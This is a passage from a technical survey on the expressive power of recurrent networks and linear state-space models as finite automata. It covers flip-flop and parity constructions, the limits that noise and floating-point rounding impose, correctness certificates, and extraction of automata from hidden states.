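Suppose the input is the same at every step. The first neuron's v is constant, and its next state is an increasing function of its current state. The state therefore keeps moving in the direction of its first step, and since it stays between −1 and 1, it converges. The second neuron's v depends continuously on the input and the first neuron's state, so it converges too. With v at its limit, the second neuron's update has at most three fixed points, and between neighbouring ones it moves the state in only one direction. Once v is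 close enough to its limit, the remaining changes in v cannot keep driving the state back and forth, so the state also converges. The same argument applies to each later neuron in turn.

(Knorozova and Ronca's lemma covers a wider class of activation functions, for which this step can fail. A unit that clips h + v to the range from 0 to 1 leaves every state in that range unchanged if v is 0. Inputs that shrink towards 0 can still push it from one end of the range to the other and back forever, if they shrink slowly enough.)

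The parity automaton, by contrast, alternates between its two states for as long as it reads ones. The state map ψ would have to assign the hidden states h₁, h₂, h₃, … alternately to "even" and "odd", although these hidden states converge to a limit h*. If ψ is defined at h* and continuous there, it sends all hidden states close enough to h* to the same automaton state as h*, so the alternation has to stop.

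The proof uses continuity only in this last step, which requires h* to belong to X′, the set of hidden states on which ψ is defined. In their appendix, Knorozova and Ronca show that the states converge and treat this as a contradiction, without showing that the limit lies in X′. Their definition does not guarantee that it does, because it only requires that the network never leave X′.

A single neuron shows that this matters. Let w = ½, let v always be 0, and start at 1. The states are 1, 0.462, 0.227, 0.113 and so on, approaching 0 but never reaching it. If X′ contains only these states, each is a positive distance from all the others, so the map that labels them alternately "even" and "odd" is continuous. This map also satisfies the transition equation for the automaton that swaps its two states on every letter. Under the literal definition, a neuron with a positive weight therefore represents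 an automaton that is not group-free.

The theorem about implementation has the same loophole, since an output grounding can also separate infinitely many numbers that approach a limit, as it did for the base-4 unit. The loophole closes if either the network's state set is closed or the output set Y is compact. If the state set is closed, it contains h*, and the output letter is continuous there. Flip-flop neurons satisfy this condition because their intervals are closed. If Y is compact, the outputs converge to a vector in Y, and all outputs close enough to that vector stand for the same letter.

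For automata other than parity, a constant input may not be enough. Knorozova and Ronca state in their proof that every automaton that is not group-free has a single letter whose repetition changes the state forever, but the language (abab)* is a counterexample. It is not star-free, because it contains (ab)ⁿ only for even n, yet repeating just a or just b soon leads to a rejecting state that the automaton can never leave. Repeating ab does make the automaton's state after each complete ab change forever. We can still prove the theorem by looking at the neurons only at those moments. Two increasing updates in a row make another increasing update, so these states converge as before.

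### Negative weights, loops and multiplication

If the weight w is −2 instead of 2, the intervals in the first table stay the same, but inputs from −0.533 to 0.533 switch the neuron between low and high instead of preserving its state. Knorozova and Ronca call this command *toggle*. A neuron that receives 0 at every step changes state each time, so its state records whether a string has odd length, which is not a star-free property.

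It still cannot track the parity of the ones, because the letter 0 must leave the parity unchanged and this neuron has no *read* command. Under either of the two conditions above, no cascade of these neurons implements PARITY either. If we repeat the string 01, the parity changes with every repetition, but the neurons' states after each complete 01 converge. This holds whatever the signs of their weights, because two decreasing updates in a row make an increasing one. Knorozova and Ronca conjecture that such neurons cannot represent any group semiautomaton. The same argument supports this for cascades, if we repeat a pair made of the group's neutral element and some other element. Exactly which languages become possible with negative weights is an open question.

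*Loops.* If neurons may also see later neurons, flip-flops are enough for every regular function. Knorozova and Ronca derive this from a decomposition theorem by Letichevsky, which plays the role of the Krohn–Rhodes theorem for networks with loops. Parity takes two neurons with positive weights. On a 0 both receive 0 and keep their bits. On a 1, p copies q's bit while q takes the opposite of p's:

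p′ = tanh(2p + 5q),  q′ = tanh(2q − 5p).

A high or low state is at least 0.707 in size, so these inputs are always strong enough to *set* or *reset*. A feedforward stage can switch them off when the letter is 0. Each 1 moves the pair (p, q) one step through the cycle (low, low), (low, high), (high, high), (high, low) and back to the start, so the network is a counter modulo four. The number of ones is odd exactly when the two bits differ, so the network also represents the parity automaton through the coarser state map, which records only whether they differ.

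A second-order neuron multiplies its state by v instead of adding v, so its update is h′ = tanh(whv). A positive v preserves the sign of the state and a negative v reverses it. With w = 2 and the same low and high intervals as before, any v of at least 0.623 means "stay" and any v of at most −0.623 means "swap". In the worst case, a state of 0.707 with v = −0.623 gives tanh(−0.881), or −0.707. Setting v = 1 for the letter 0 and v = −1 for the letter 1 makes this single neuron a parity automaton with a margin of 1.41.

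Knorozova and Ronca define a *group neuron* for any finite group in the same way as a flip-flop neuron, with one interval of states and one interval of inputs for each element. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, cascades that also contain neurons for every simple group would implement all regular functions. The second-order neuron implements only the two-element group. Cascades with such neurons can count modulo four or eight, since each binary digit changes when all the lower ones are 1. Counting modulo three needs a neuron for the three-element group.

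### Three states per neuron

The results so far concern regular functions and leave open whether cascades with positive weights can implement functions that no finite automaton can. Knorozova and Ronca (2024) rule this out for functions with an *identity letter*, a letter that one can insert anywhere in a string without changing the output. The *read* command is an identity letter for the flip-flop, and 0 is one for parity. The language (ab)* has none, but if we add a third letter, c, and set s to 0 for it, the cascade above ignores c.

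Inserting the identity letter any number of times leaves all future outputs unchanged, and the hidden state converges as the letter repeats. Two hidden states that converge to the same limit must therefore give the same outputs for all future inputs, so we only need to count the possible limits. Each neuron's limit is a fixed point of h′ = tanh(wh + v), where v depends on the limits of the earlier neurons. With w = 2, the slope of the update at a fixed point h is 2(1 − h²), which is more than 1 if |h| < 0.707 and less than 1 if |h| > 0.707, whatever v is.

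This allows at most one fixed point below −0.707, one between −0.707 and 0.707, and one above 0.707. Two neighbouring fixed points cannot both have slopes below 1 or both have slopes above 1, because the update's graph would have to cross the line h′ = h twice in a row in the same direction. At a fixed point at ±0.707, the graph only touches the line, and Knorozova and Ronca's proof also covers this case.

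Once we know the limits of the earlier neurons, the zone is thus enough to identify the limit of the next one. For n neurons, n choices among three zones identify the whole limit, so at most 3ⁿ hidden states behave differently from one another. Knorozova and Ronca construct the corresponding automaton, a cascade of n semiautomata with three states each. (Their proof also applies ψ to a limit without showing that the limit belongs to X′, and the same two conditions repair it.)

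A flip-flop needs only two states, but the neuron can also have a third. If the neuron tanh(2h + v) starts at exactly 0, inputs of 0 keep it there until the first 3 (*set*) or −3 (*reset*). It therefore has three possible states, "high", "low" and "nothing stored yet", which reaches the limit of 3¹. In practice, the third state is fragile, because even the smallest error moves the neuron away from 0 permanently.

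The bound gives a minimum size for a cascade. Checking whether a list of bits sums to exactly 16 takes 18 automaton states, one for each count from 0 to 16 and one for any higher count. Two neurons provide at most nine states, so the cascade needs at least three neurons. No cascade with positive weights can compute the running total of a list of integers, or even whether the total of a list of −1s, 0s and 1s is positive, negative or zero. These functions have 0 as an identity letter and need infinitely many states. Whether such cascades can recognize nonregular languages without an identity letter is still open.

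### Linear models with non-negative eigenvalues

In linear recurrent models, the eigenvalues of the transition matrices play a role similar to that of the neurons' weights. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales certain vectors, so an eigenvalue of −1 reverses such a vector at every step, which is enough to track parity. In exact arithmetic, repeated multiplication by one fixed matrix with only non-negative eigenvalues can never make the state alternate forever.

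*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) examines this limit for Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent layer used in language models. Its hidden state is a matrix S with the update

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the model computes the numbers α and β and the vectors k and v from the input. If k has length 1, I − βkkᵀ has eigenvalues 1 and 1 − β. Both are non-negative if β lies between 0 and 1, but 1 − β can be as low as −1 if β can go up to 2.

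One such layer with non-negative eigenvalues can act as a flip-flop. Setting α = β = 1 and k = (1, 0, …, 0) replaces the first row of S with v, which implements *set* or *reset*. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 leaves S unchanged, which implements *read*. Each further layer can use the states of the layers below it, so stacked layers form a cascade, and by the Krohn–Rhodes theorem such stacks can recognise every star-free language.

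Unlike cascades of tanh neurons with positive weights, these models can also recognise some languages that are not star-free. The paper gives two constructions. The first uses rounding to recognise (aa)*, the strings of a's with even length. It sets k = (−3, 4)/5 and β = 1 and rounds every product to a multiple of 1/25. In exact arithmetic, the resulting matrix is a projection, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. With rounding, it maps (9, 8)/25 to (10, 7)/25 and back. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that linear models with non-negative eigenvalues cannot recognise (aa)*, but they assumed exact arithmetic. The number format therefore also affects which counters are possible.

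The second construction works in exact arithmetic and recognises (abab)*. The matrices are

A(a) = [1 1; 0 1],  A(b) = [1 0; −1 1].

A(a) and A(b) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue. But reading ab multiplies the state by A(b)A(a) = [1 1; −1 0], and under this matrix every nonzero vector first returns to its original value after six applications. If the hidden state starts at (1, 0), it therefore determines the number of ab blocks modulo six, and so whether that number is even. A star-free check, like the cascade for (ab)*, can reject all strings that do not consist of ab blocks.

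The proof for tanh neurons relied on the fact that combining increasing updates of a single number gives another increasing update. Non-negative eigenvalues are not preserved in the same way, because the product of matrices that have them can be a kind of rotation. The two matrices in the construction do not have the form I − βkkᵀ, so it does not apply to Gated DeltaNet itself. The exact class of languages that Gated DeltaNet can recognise with non-negative eigenvalues remains unknown.

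Trained models only partly follow these limits. In *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024), Terzić, Hersche and colleagues trained single-layer models on strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. On parity, an ordinary recurrent network, with loops between its neurons, scored 100%. Mamba, a state-space model with positive diagonal transition matrices, scored 50%, no better than guessing. But Mamba scored 100% on a star-free task equivalent to checking whether a string's first and last letters match.

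The 2026 paper tests models with 275 million parameters on programs that assign values to variables. The models were trained on programs of 8 to 256 assignments and tested on programs of up to 64,000. On star-free programs, which only overwrite variables with constants, Gated DeltaNet had perfect accuracy at every length, with or without negative eigenvalues. It did equally well when the programs also added numbers to variables modulo a fixed number, which is not star-free. For the version with non-negative eigenvalues, this is better than the two constructions suggest. The versions differed only on programs that swap variables. Both learned these at the training lengths, but the version with non-negative eigenvalues began to fail as soon as the programs got longer, while the one with negative eigenvalues kept working up to about ten times the training length.

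## What noise and rounding do to an implementation

Most of the proofs so far assume that a network computes with exact real numbers. In practice, a computer rounds almost every result, and an analog circuit adds noise. These imperfections explain why recurrent networks can compute anything a computer can according to some theorems, but are no more powerful than finite automata according to others.

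### Exact numbers and fixed precision

A *Turing machine* is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991) that a network with fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They lowered this number to about 1,000 in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992). Their units clip a weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1, and all weights are fractions.

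Single units hold the unlimited memory. A unit stores the count s as the number 1 − 2⁻ˢ, which in binary is 0.11…1 with s ones. The network adds one to the count by halving the number and adding ½, and subtracts one by doubling the number and subtracting 1. It can also test for zero by doubling the number and clipping the result, which gives 0 if the count is zero and 1 otherwise. Three such counters and a finite control unit are enough to simulate any Turing machine.

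A network with a single counter can recognize Rabin and Scott's nonregular language, in which each string has two equally long blocks of zeros separated by a one. The network adds one for each zero in the first block, subtracts one for each zero in the second, and checks that the count reaches zero exactly at the end.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, this counter counts only to 24. Numbers in this format have 24 significant binary digits, so the 25th addition, which should give 1 − 2⁻²⁵, rounds to 1. The counter is then stuck at 1, because subtracting one gives 2 · 1 − 1 = 1. Noise is even more harmful, because each subtraction doubles any error. An error of one millionth grows to more than 1 after 20 subtractions.

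The two groups of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about arithmetic. With exact arithmetic, the number of digits in a unit can grow with the input. If the number of digits is fixed, the earlier limit on the number of configurations applies. In the notation of *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), this limit is 2ᵏᴰ states for D units with k bits each. What a network can compute also depends on its weights. *Recurrent Neural Networks and Finite Automata* (Siegelmann, 1996) explains that networks of clipping units are equivalent to finite automata if their weights are integers, to Turing machines if the weights are rational, and to something more powerful than Turing machines if the weights can be any real numbers. With integer weights and inputs, a clipped sum is always 0 or 1, so a unit cannot store a long count.

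The bound of 2ᵏᴰ states is the same whether a network computes parity perfectly, fails on every second string or has random weights, so we can't use it to determine which automaton the network is. It is also too large for the earlier test, which tries all strings up to a length set by the number of states. Ten units with 32 bits each have 2³²⁰ possible states, or about 10⁹⁶. To show that such a network implements parity, we still have to show that its reachable states fall into two groups that follow the parity table.

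### Bounded noise and Casey's theorem

Suppose that noise can shift each coordinate of the hidden state by up to η after every step, and that the network's outputs must still always be correct. Casey proved that such a network must organise its hidden states like the minimal automaton. As *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* formulates the theorem, the hidden states form disjoint closed regions with nonempty interiors, one for each automaton state. Forcada's region condition developed from this theorem.

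The regions cannot overlap because no hidden state can be reached by two strings that lead to different states of the minimal automaton. This is also why equal outputs gave a well-defined state map. Each region has an interior because the noise can move the hidden state anywhere within η of where it would otherwise be.

If a network is only known to match the automaton's outputs in exact arithmetic, the guarantee is much weaker. For example, the parity unit hₜ = ½(1 − 2uₜ)hₜ₋₁ has zero margin, so it fails for any positive η.

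Casey also concluded, correctly, that networks with this kind of noise can do no more than finite automata, but the proof was flawed. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, pointed out that it relied on a false claim, that a compact set can contain only finitely many disjoint sets with nonempty interiors. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 contains infinitely many disjoint intervals, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. The proof also used an argument that assumed the language was regular, which was what it was supposed to show. *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (Casey, 1998) restated the theorem in more general terms and gave a new proof of the corollary.

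Noise prevents a network's regions from shrinking towards zero as the intervals in the counterexample do. After any nonempty string, the set of possible hidden states contains a cube with sides of length 2η. In a network of d tanh units, all these cubes lie inside a larger cube with sides of length 2 + 2η, so at most (1 + 1/η)ᵈ of them can be disjoint. A single unit with η = 0.1 can therefore distinguish at most 11 classes of nonempty strings.

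Both running examples can tolerate considerable noise. The unit tanh(2h + u), with inputs of 4, −4 and 0 for *set*, *reset* and *read*, still works when the noise bound η is 0.25. The interval from 0.45 to 1.25 can stand for "high" and the interval from −1.25 to −0.45 for "low". In the worst case for *read*, the unit goes from 0.45 to tanh(0.9) = 0.716, and the noise lowers this to 0.466, which is still in the "high" interval. In the worst case for *set*, the unit goes from −1.25 to tanh(1.5) − 0.25, or about 0.66. The second-order unit tanh(2vh), with v = 1 for the letter 0 and v = −1 for the letter 1, tracks parity with the same intervals and noise bound.

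### Loops and attractors

A string w is a *loop* at the automaton state q if reading w in state q leads back to q. In a network that tolerates noise, reading w maps the region for q into itself, and the resulting states lie at least η from the region's edge, since otherwise noise could push the hidden state out. If the network reads w repeatedly without noise, the hidden state stays in the region and approaches an *attractor*, a set of states that draws in nearby states. Casey describes these attractors precisely.

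In the flip-flop tanh(2h + u), *read* is a loop at both states, and repeating it takes the unit to 0.957 or −0.957. *Set* is a loop only at "high", and with u = 4 its attractor is about 0.9999. So one region can contain several attractors, one for each loop. In the parity unit tanh(2vh), the letter 0 is a loop at both states and again has the attractors 0.957 and −0.957. The letter 1 switches the state, so the string 11 is a loop at both states, and a unit that reads only ones alternates between the same two numbers.

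The unit hₜ = (1 − 2uₜ)hₜ₋₁ also computes parity in exact arithmetic, but it has no attractors. The letter 0 leaves every hidden state unchanged, including any that are slightly wrong. If every step adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 1 after 100 steps, and the sign of the state is wrong about 16% of the time.

### Random noise allows only regular languages

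Casey's theorem requires outputs that are always right, which is impossible with Gaussian noise. Gaussian errors have no upper limit, so the network has some chance of ending up in any region of hidden states after any string. Maass and Orponen therefore require only a *reliability* of ε, which means that the network accepts each string in the language with probability at least ½ + ε and every other string with probability at most ½ − ε.

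A network with noise can provably recognise only regular languages if its hidden states are bounded and the probability density of the noise is reasonably smooth. This holds however weak the noise is, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers. Any noise of this kind therefore breaks the counters that make exact networks as powerful as Turing machines.

The proof replaces single hidden states with probability distributions over them. Each string leads to one distribution, which the noise smooths, so it cannot have arbitrarily fine detail. Finitely many distributions are therefore enough to approximate all of them to any given accuracy. If two strings lead to nearly the same distribution, their probabilities of acceptance remain nearly equal when the same continuation is added to both, because further steps cannot increase the difference between the distributions. The required reliability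 leaves a gap of 2ε between the acceptance probabilities of accepted and rejected strings, so if the two distributions are close enough, the network must accept both extended strings or reject both. There are therefore only finitely many classes of strings, and by the theorem that Rabin and Scott credit to Nerode, the language is regular.

In the other direction, Maass and Orponen show that for every regular language over two letters, some recurrent network recognises the language perfectly despite any noise up to a positive bound η, which depends on the language. Omlin and Giles's stability proof is consistent with this result, because its separate intervals for high and low signals allow for small errors.

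The harm noise does depends more on how precisely the noisy state determines the original state than on how far the noise moves it. Maass and Orponen compare two kinds of noise for a unit with values between −1 and 1. One moves a value x into a small range around −x, and the other moves it within a range around x that is ten times wider. The first can move the value much further but seems less harmful, because the network can still recover x quite precisely.

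### Gaussian noise erases the distant past

For regular languages, it makes a great difference whether the noise has an upper limit. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, study Gaussian noise and other noise that can occasionally move a state a long way. They prove that a network with such noise can recognise a language if and only if it has the form

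L = E₁ ∪ U*E₂,

where U is the alphabet, U* is the set of all strings over it, and E₁ and E₂ are finite sets of strings. A string is in L if it is one of the strings in E₁ or ends with one of the strings in E₂. For long strings, only a bounded number of final letters count. (Maass and Sontag also express the result by saying that the first r and the last r letters decide. This is true but weaker, since the first letter alone decides whether a string begins with 0, and that language is not of the required form.)

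A noisy network can therefore recognise the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0. It cannot recognise PARITY, because the answer depends on every letter. It also cannot implement a flip-flop, because any number of *read* commands may follow the last *set* or *reset*. Without the *read* command, the latest command would determine the state, so noise would have no lasting effect. Michael Rabin found the same class of languages in 1963 for probabilistic automata in which every transition has a positive probability.

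The proof uses *Doeblin's condition*, which requires a constant c > 0 and a fixed distribution p such that, for any current hidden state and letter, the next state is drawn from p with probability at least c. Because p does not depend on the current state, a step that draws from p erases everything the network had stored. Gaussian noise satisfies the condition because it can move any hidden state into the same part of the state space.

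Suppose two copies of the network start in different hidden states and read the same letters. Whenever such a step occurs, we can let both copies draw the same state from p, and they stay together from then on. The probability that they are still apart after r letters is at most (1 − c)ʳ, so their acceptance probabilities differ by at most this amount.

Choose r so that (1 − c)ʳ < 2ε, and take any string w of length r and any string v. Reading vw is the same as reading w from the hidden state that v produces, so the probabilities of accepting w and vw differ by less than 2ε. If only one of these strings were in the language, the probabilities would differ by at least 2ε. So vw is in the language exactly when w is, whatever v is.

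With c = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the condition is 0.99ʳ < 0.5. It first holds at r = 69, since 0.99⁶⁸ is about 0.505 and 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.4998. Only the last 69 letters can therefore matter, even though a reliability of 0.25 requires the network to be right just three times out of four.

How restrictive the theorem is in practice depends on c, which shrinks very quickly as the noise gets weaker. For the unit tanh(2h + u) with Gaussian noise added inside the tanh, 2h + u varies over a range of 4 as h changes. c is the area of overlap between two Gaussian curves centred at the ends of this range.

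| Standard deviation of the noise | c | Letters after which the past cannot matter (ε = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.78 | about 0.01 | about 70 |
| 0.5 | 0.00006 | about 11,000 |
| 0.25 | 10⁻¹⁵ | over 500 trillion |

These are upper limits, and the unit may lose its state sooner. With weak Gaussian noise, the unit can still work as a flip-flop for longer than anyone will run it, but it does not implement one if that requires being reliable at every length.

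For the languages that noisy networks can still recognize, Maass and Sontag build a network that passes the last d letters along a chain of d layers and accepts or rejects the string based only on those letters. They make the noise relatively weak by multiplying all weights and thresholds by a large number. Each result depends on a fixed number of noisy steps, so the total probability of an error can be made as small as we like. But in a flip-flop that has to hold its bit indefinitely, even a tiny probability of error per step eventually adds up.

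### Rounding depends on the number format

Unlike noise, rounding gives the same result every time, as long as the computer does the same operations in the same order. A flip-flop in floating-point arithmetic can therefore hold its bit forever. But rounding also changes the laws of arithmetic. Nowak and colleagues give an example in 32-bit floating point, where the sum of 1 and 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴:

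(1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ = 0,  1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) = 1.

Rounding makes addition non-associative, so the result depends on where we put the brackets. This is a particular problem for linear recurrent models, because computers regroup their steps to process long strings in parallel. Nowak and colleagues require the order of operations within each update to be fixed and each update to finish before the next one starts. Some hardware changes the order from one run to the next. The same hidden state and letter can then lead to different next states, so the network has no transition table to compare with an automaton's.

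They apply this approach to *diagonal* state-space models, in which each coordinate z of the hidden state has its own update z′ = az + b. The input determines a and b. Suppose a is never negative and the computer uses floating-point numbers. If one value of z is larger than another, multiplying by a, adding b and rounding can make them equal but cannot reverse their order. The same is true of any sequence of updates. When a string repeats, the value of z after each repetition can therefore move in only one direction, as with tanh neurons with positive weights. It eventually stops changing because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers.

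The exception involving limits does not apply here, because z reaches its final value instead of only approaching it. Each layer is therefore group-free, and so is any stack of such layers, which means that no such model can recognise PARITY. The rounding method that let a Gated DeltaNet layer recognise (aa)* does not work here, because that method uses a matrix that mixes two coordinates.

Unsigned integers behave differently because they wrap around when they get too large. With four bits, the numbers run from 0 to 15, and 15 + 1 gives 0. Nowak and colleagues build a parity network with a single coordinate that starts at 15. The network adds 8 to it for each 1 and leaves it unchanged for each 0. Since 15 + 8 = 23 wraps around to 7, and 7 + 8 = 15, the state is 15 after an even number of ones and 7 after an odd number. The multiplier a is always 1, which is not negative, but the argument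 above does not apply because wrapping around reverses the order of 7 and 15.

An earlier theorem by Yash Sarrof and colleagues (2024) ruled out parity for these models in "finite precision". Nowak and colleagues' example shows that the theorem depends on an unstated assumption of floating-point arithmetic. Negative multipliers make parity possible in floating point too, as in the update z′ = −z. The table gives the number of layers that diagonal models need to count ones modulo various numbers.

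| Arithmetic | Multipliers | Modulo 2 | Modulo 4 | Modulo 3 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| floating point | never negative | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| floating point | any sign | one | two | impossible |
| unsigned integers | never negative | one | one | impossible |

Nowak and colleagues write in their abstract that unsigned integers allow counting modulo any even number, but a corollary in their appendix restricts this to powers of two. Counting modulo 6, for example, would also require counting modulo 3, and neither number format provides a group with three elements.

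Rounding can even let a network compute functions that its written formula cannot. Some integer formats *clamp* out-of-range results to the nearest end of the range. If the range is −7 to 7, subtracting 7, clamping, adding 7 and clamping again turns −3 into 0 but leaves 3 unchanged. These steps compute the activation function max(0, x), although the formula contains only additions. Nowak and colleagues show that with this trick a recurrence that looks linear can follow any finite automaton.

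Models with other matrices can count modulo three in exact arithmetic, for example by rotating a point through a third of a turn for each 1. But the rotation matrix contains √3/2, which has no exact floating-point representation. *Complex KDA* (2026) warns that small errors in the angle can add up over many updates. If each rotation is off by 0.001 radians in the same direction, then after 1,048 ones the point is closer to a wrong position than to the right one. The quarter turns used earlier for parity avoid this problem because their matrix contains only 0, 1 and −1.

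### When the number format does not matter

Dankowiakowski and Ronca (2025), in *Metric Automata Theory*, look for networks that work regardless of such details. They observe that "finite precision" means different things in different papers. They instead allow real-valued states but require the state space to consist of finitely many compact, connected pieces. A convergent sequence of states must then eventually stay within a single piece. This rules out infinitely many separate states that approach a limit, the loophole in the results on tanh neurons. They also define a notion of robustness under which a floating-point approximation of the network still implements the same automaton.

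Proofs show that state-space models cannot robustly recognise the flip-flop language, whereas xLSTM, a recurrent network with nonlinear updates, can robustly recognise all star-free languages. Suppose the update for the *read* command is z′ = az. If a is between 0 and 1, each *read* brings the values for "high" and "low" closer together, so no gap between them can last. If a is exactly 1, the gap lasts, but every error persists too. A tanh unit can keep the two values apart and still correct errors, because its update shrinks distances near 0.957 and −0.957 and stretches them near 0.

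This seems to conflict with Mamba's perfect score on a star-free task with strings of up to 500 letters. Dankowiakowski and Ronca describe Mamba's behaviour as "Works, until it doesn't". Its states for different stored values move closer together, but a few straight boundaries can still separate them for a long time. For parity, they prove that Mamba has no arrangement of states that can be separated this way, which is consistent with its failure on that task.

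### A certificate based on one invariant set

To prove that a particular network is right on strings of every length, we can look for a set of hidden states that it never leaves. In *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, Zacharie Bugaud does this for networks of the form hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + u(xₜ)), where u(xₜ) is a fixed vector for the letter xₜ. Bugaud calls a set of hidden states *forward-invariant* if reading any letter from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. The certificate is a forward-invariant set on which the output has a positive margin.

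The language of strings that contain at least one 1 is a simple example. The unit tanh(2h + 3u) starts at −1 and accepts if its state is positive. The interval from ½ to 1 is forward-invariant because it is the "high" region of the flip-flop tanh(2h + u), and inputs of 0 and 3 never move the state out of that region. The unit therefore accepts forever after the first 1. To show that it never accepts a string of zeros, however long, we need a second interval, from −1 to −½, which is invariant only under the letter 0.

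Bugaud proves that this kind of certificate can exist only if the minimal automaton has an *absorbing* accepting state, which every letter leaves unchanged. Once the hidden state is in the certified set, the network accepts however the input continues, so the automaton must too. PARITY has no such state, because a 1 always changes the answer. The flip-flop has none either, because *reset* takes it out of "high".

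This limits the certificate, not what networks can implement. If we reverse the outputs of the unit tanh(2h + 3u), it recognises the strings without a 1 and is just as reliable. But the new accepting state is not absorbing, so the certificate no longer applies. The embeddings of arbitrary automata use a separate region for each state. The union of these regions is forward-invariant, but it contains both accepting and rejecting states. A proof for parity or the flip-flop needs the separate regions and the transitions between them.

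Bugaud's experiments are consistent with this reading. A training method designed around the certificate succeeded in at most 7% of runs on languages without an absorbing accepting state, while the baseline succeeded in 63% to 100%. The method succeeded in all 350 runs on 42 patterns with such a state. Bugaud has not proved that every language with an absorbing accepting state has a certificate, so these runs are the only evidence for that claim.

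*Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* (2026) tested ten certified networks on strings of a million letters, about 67,000 times the training length, and all ten had perfect accuracy. But the certificate depends on some conditions checked only by experiment, and some networks were wrongly certified despite being too small for their task. Only one of 20 GRUs and none of 20 LSTMs met the certificate's criteria. These are two common types of recurrent network that use gates to control what they store.

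## Extracting an automaton by dividing up the hidden states

A network that tolerates noise has a separate region of hidden states for each state of the minimal automaton, but after training nobody knows where these regions are. Extraction methods divide the hidden states into finitely many cells and treat each cell as a state of an automaton. Henrik Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes the goal as a more transparent model that mimics the network "to a satisfactory degree". This is a weaker requirement than implementation, so an extracted automaton may only approximate the network.

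### The procedure on a two-neuron parity network

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, cut the range of each neuron into r equal intervals. With d neurons this gives rᵈ cells. They then build the automaton as follows:

1. The cell that contains the network's initial hidden state becomes the initial state.
2. From this hidden state, they feed the network each letter in turn and note which cell the next hidden state falls into.
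3. A cell that has not come up before becomes a new state, and they repeat step 2 from the hidden state that reached it. If the cell is already a state, the transition simply leads there.
4. A state is accepting if the network accepts at the hidden state that first reached the cell.
5. When no new cells turn up, they minimise the automaton.

As an example, take the two-neuron loop that counts ones modulo four. With u as the incoming bit, its update is

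p′ = tanh(2p + 5uq),  q′ = tanh(2q − 5up).

The hidden state (p, q) starts at (−1, −1), and the number of ones read so far is odd when p and q have opposite signs. Cutting each neuron's range at 0 gives four cells, which we can name by the signs of p and q.

| Cell | Hidden state that first reached it | after 0 | after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −− | (−1, −1) | −− | −+ | even |
| −+ | (−1.000, 0.995) | −+ | ++ | odd |
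| ++ | (0.995, 1.000) | ++ | +− | even |
| +− | (1.000, −0.995) | +− | −− | odd |

Minimising merges −− with ++ and −+ with +−, which leaves the parity automaton. A finer division gives the same result. With a hundred intervals per neuron, a run of zeros takes the network through several cells, because a value of −1 becomes −0.964 and then −0.959. Minimisation merges these cells too.

Now suppose we cut only the range of p. Reading a 1 from (−1, −1) leads to (−1.000, 0.995), where p is still negative. The procedure records a loop, finds no further cells and stops. The extracted automaton has a single state and classifies every string as even, which is wrong for the string 1. We can detect the mistake only by comparing the automaton's outputs with the network's.

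### The founding experiments

Extraction began with the observation that the hidden states of some trained networks form clusters. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small finite-state grammar. Each letter occurs at two places in the grammar and has different successors at each, so the network could not predict well from the current letter alone. They trained it on 60,000 strings averaging seven letters, then tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. The network accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others. It also made correct predictions throughout grammatical strings of more than 100 letters.

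They then grouped the hidden states by similarity. Each group matched one node of the grammar, whichever letter the network had just read. Within a group, the hidden states formed smaller groups according to the path that had led to the node. But when the network had more hidden units than it needed, the groups often didn't match the nodes, though the network could still pass the tests. If such a network is right on all strings, it still has a state map, but hidden states that stand for the same automaton state need not be close together. A method that groups hidden states by distance can therefore miss the map.

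Much of the later work uses seven small languages that Masaru Tomita chose in 1982. The state counts below include the rejecting state that the automaton can never leave, if it has one.

| Tomita language | Strings it contains | States | Star-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only ones | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 | yes |
| 3 | no odd run of zeros anywhere after an odd run of ones | 5 | no |
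| 4 | no more than two zeros in a row | 4 | yes |
| 5 | an even number of zeros and an even number of ones | 4 | no |
| 6 | the numbers of ones and zeros differ by a multiple of three | 3 | no |
| 7 | zeros, then ones, then zeros, then ones (any block may be empty) | 5 | yes |

The fifth language amounts to two parity automata running side by side.

Giles and colleagues extracted automata from a four-neuron network while it was learning the fourth language. The number of states was small at first, then rose, and finally fell to four. From then on, the minimised automaton had four states whichever r they used.

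Giles and colleagues also tried a language they did not know in advance. A program generated a random minimal automaton with ten states, and they trained four second-order networks, two with six neurons and two with ten, on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three of the four learned the training strings. One ten-neuron network gave a ten-state automaton with r = 2, and one six-neuron network gave the same automaton with r = 2, 3 and 4. The other divisions all gave different automata, most of them very large. They therefore guessed that the small, recurring automaton was correct, and it matched the one the program had generated.

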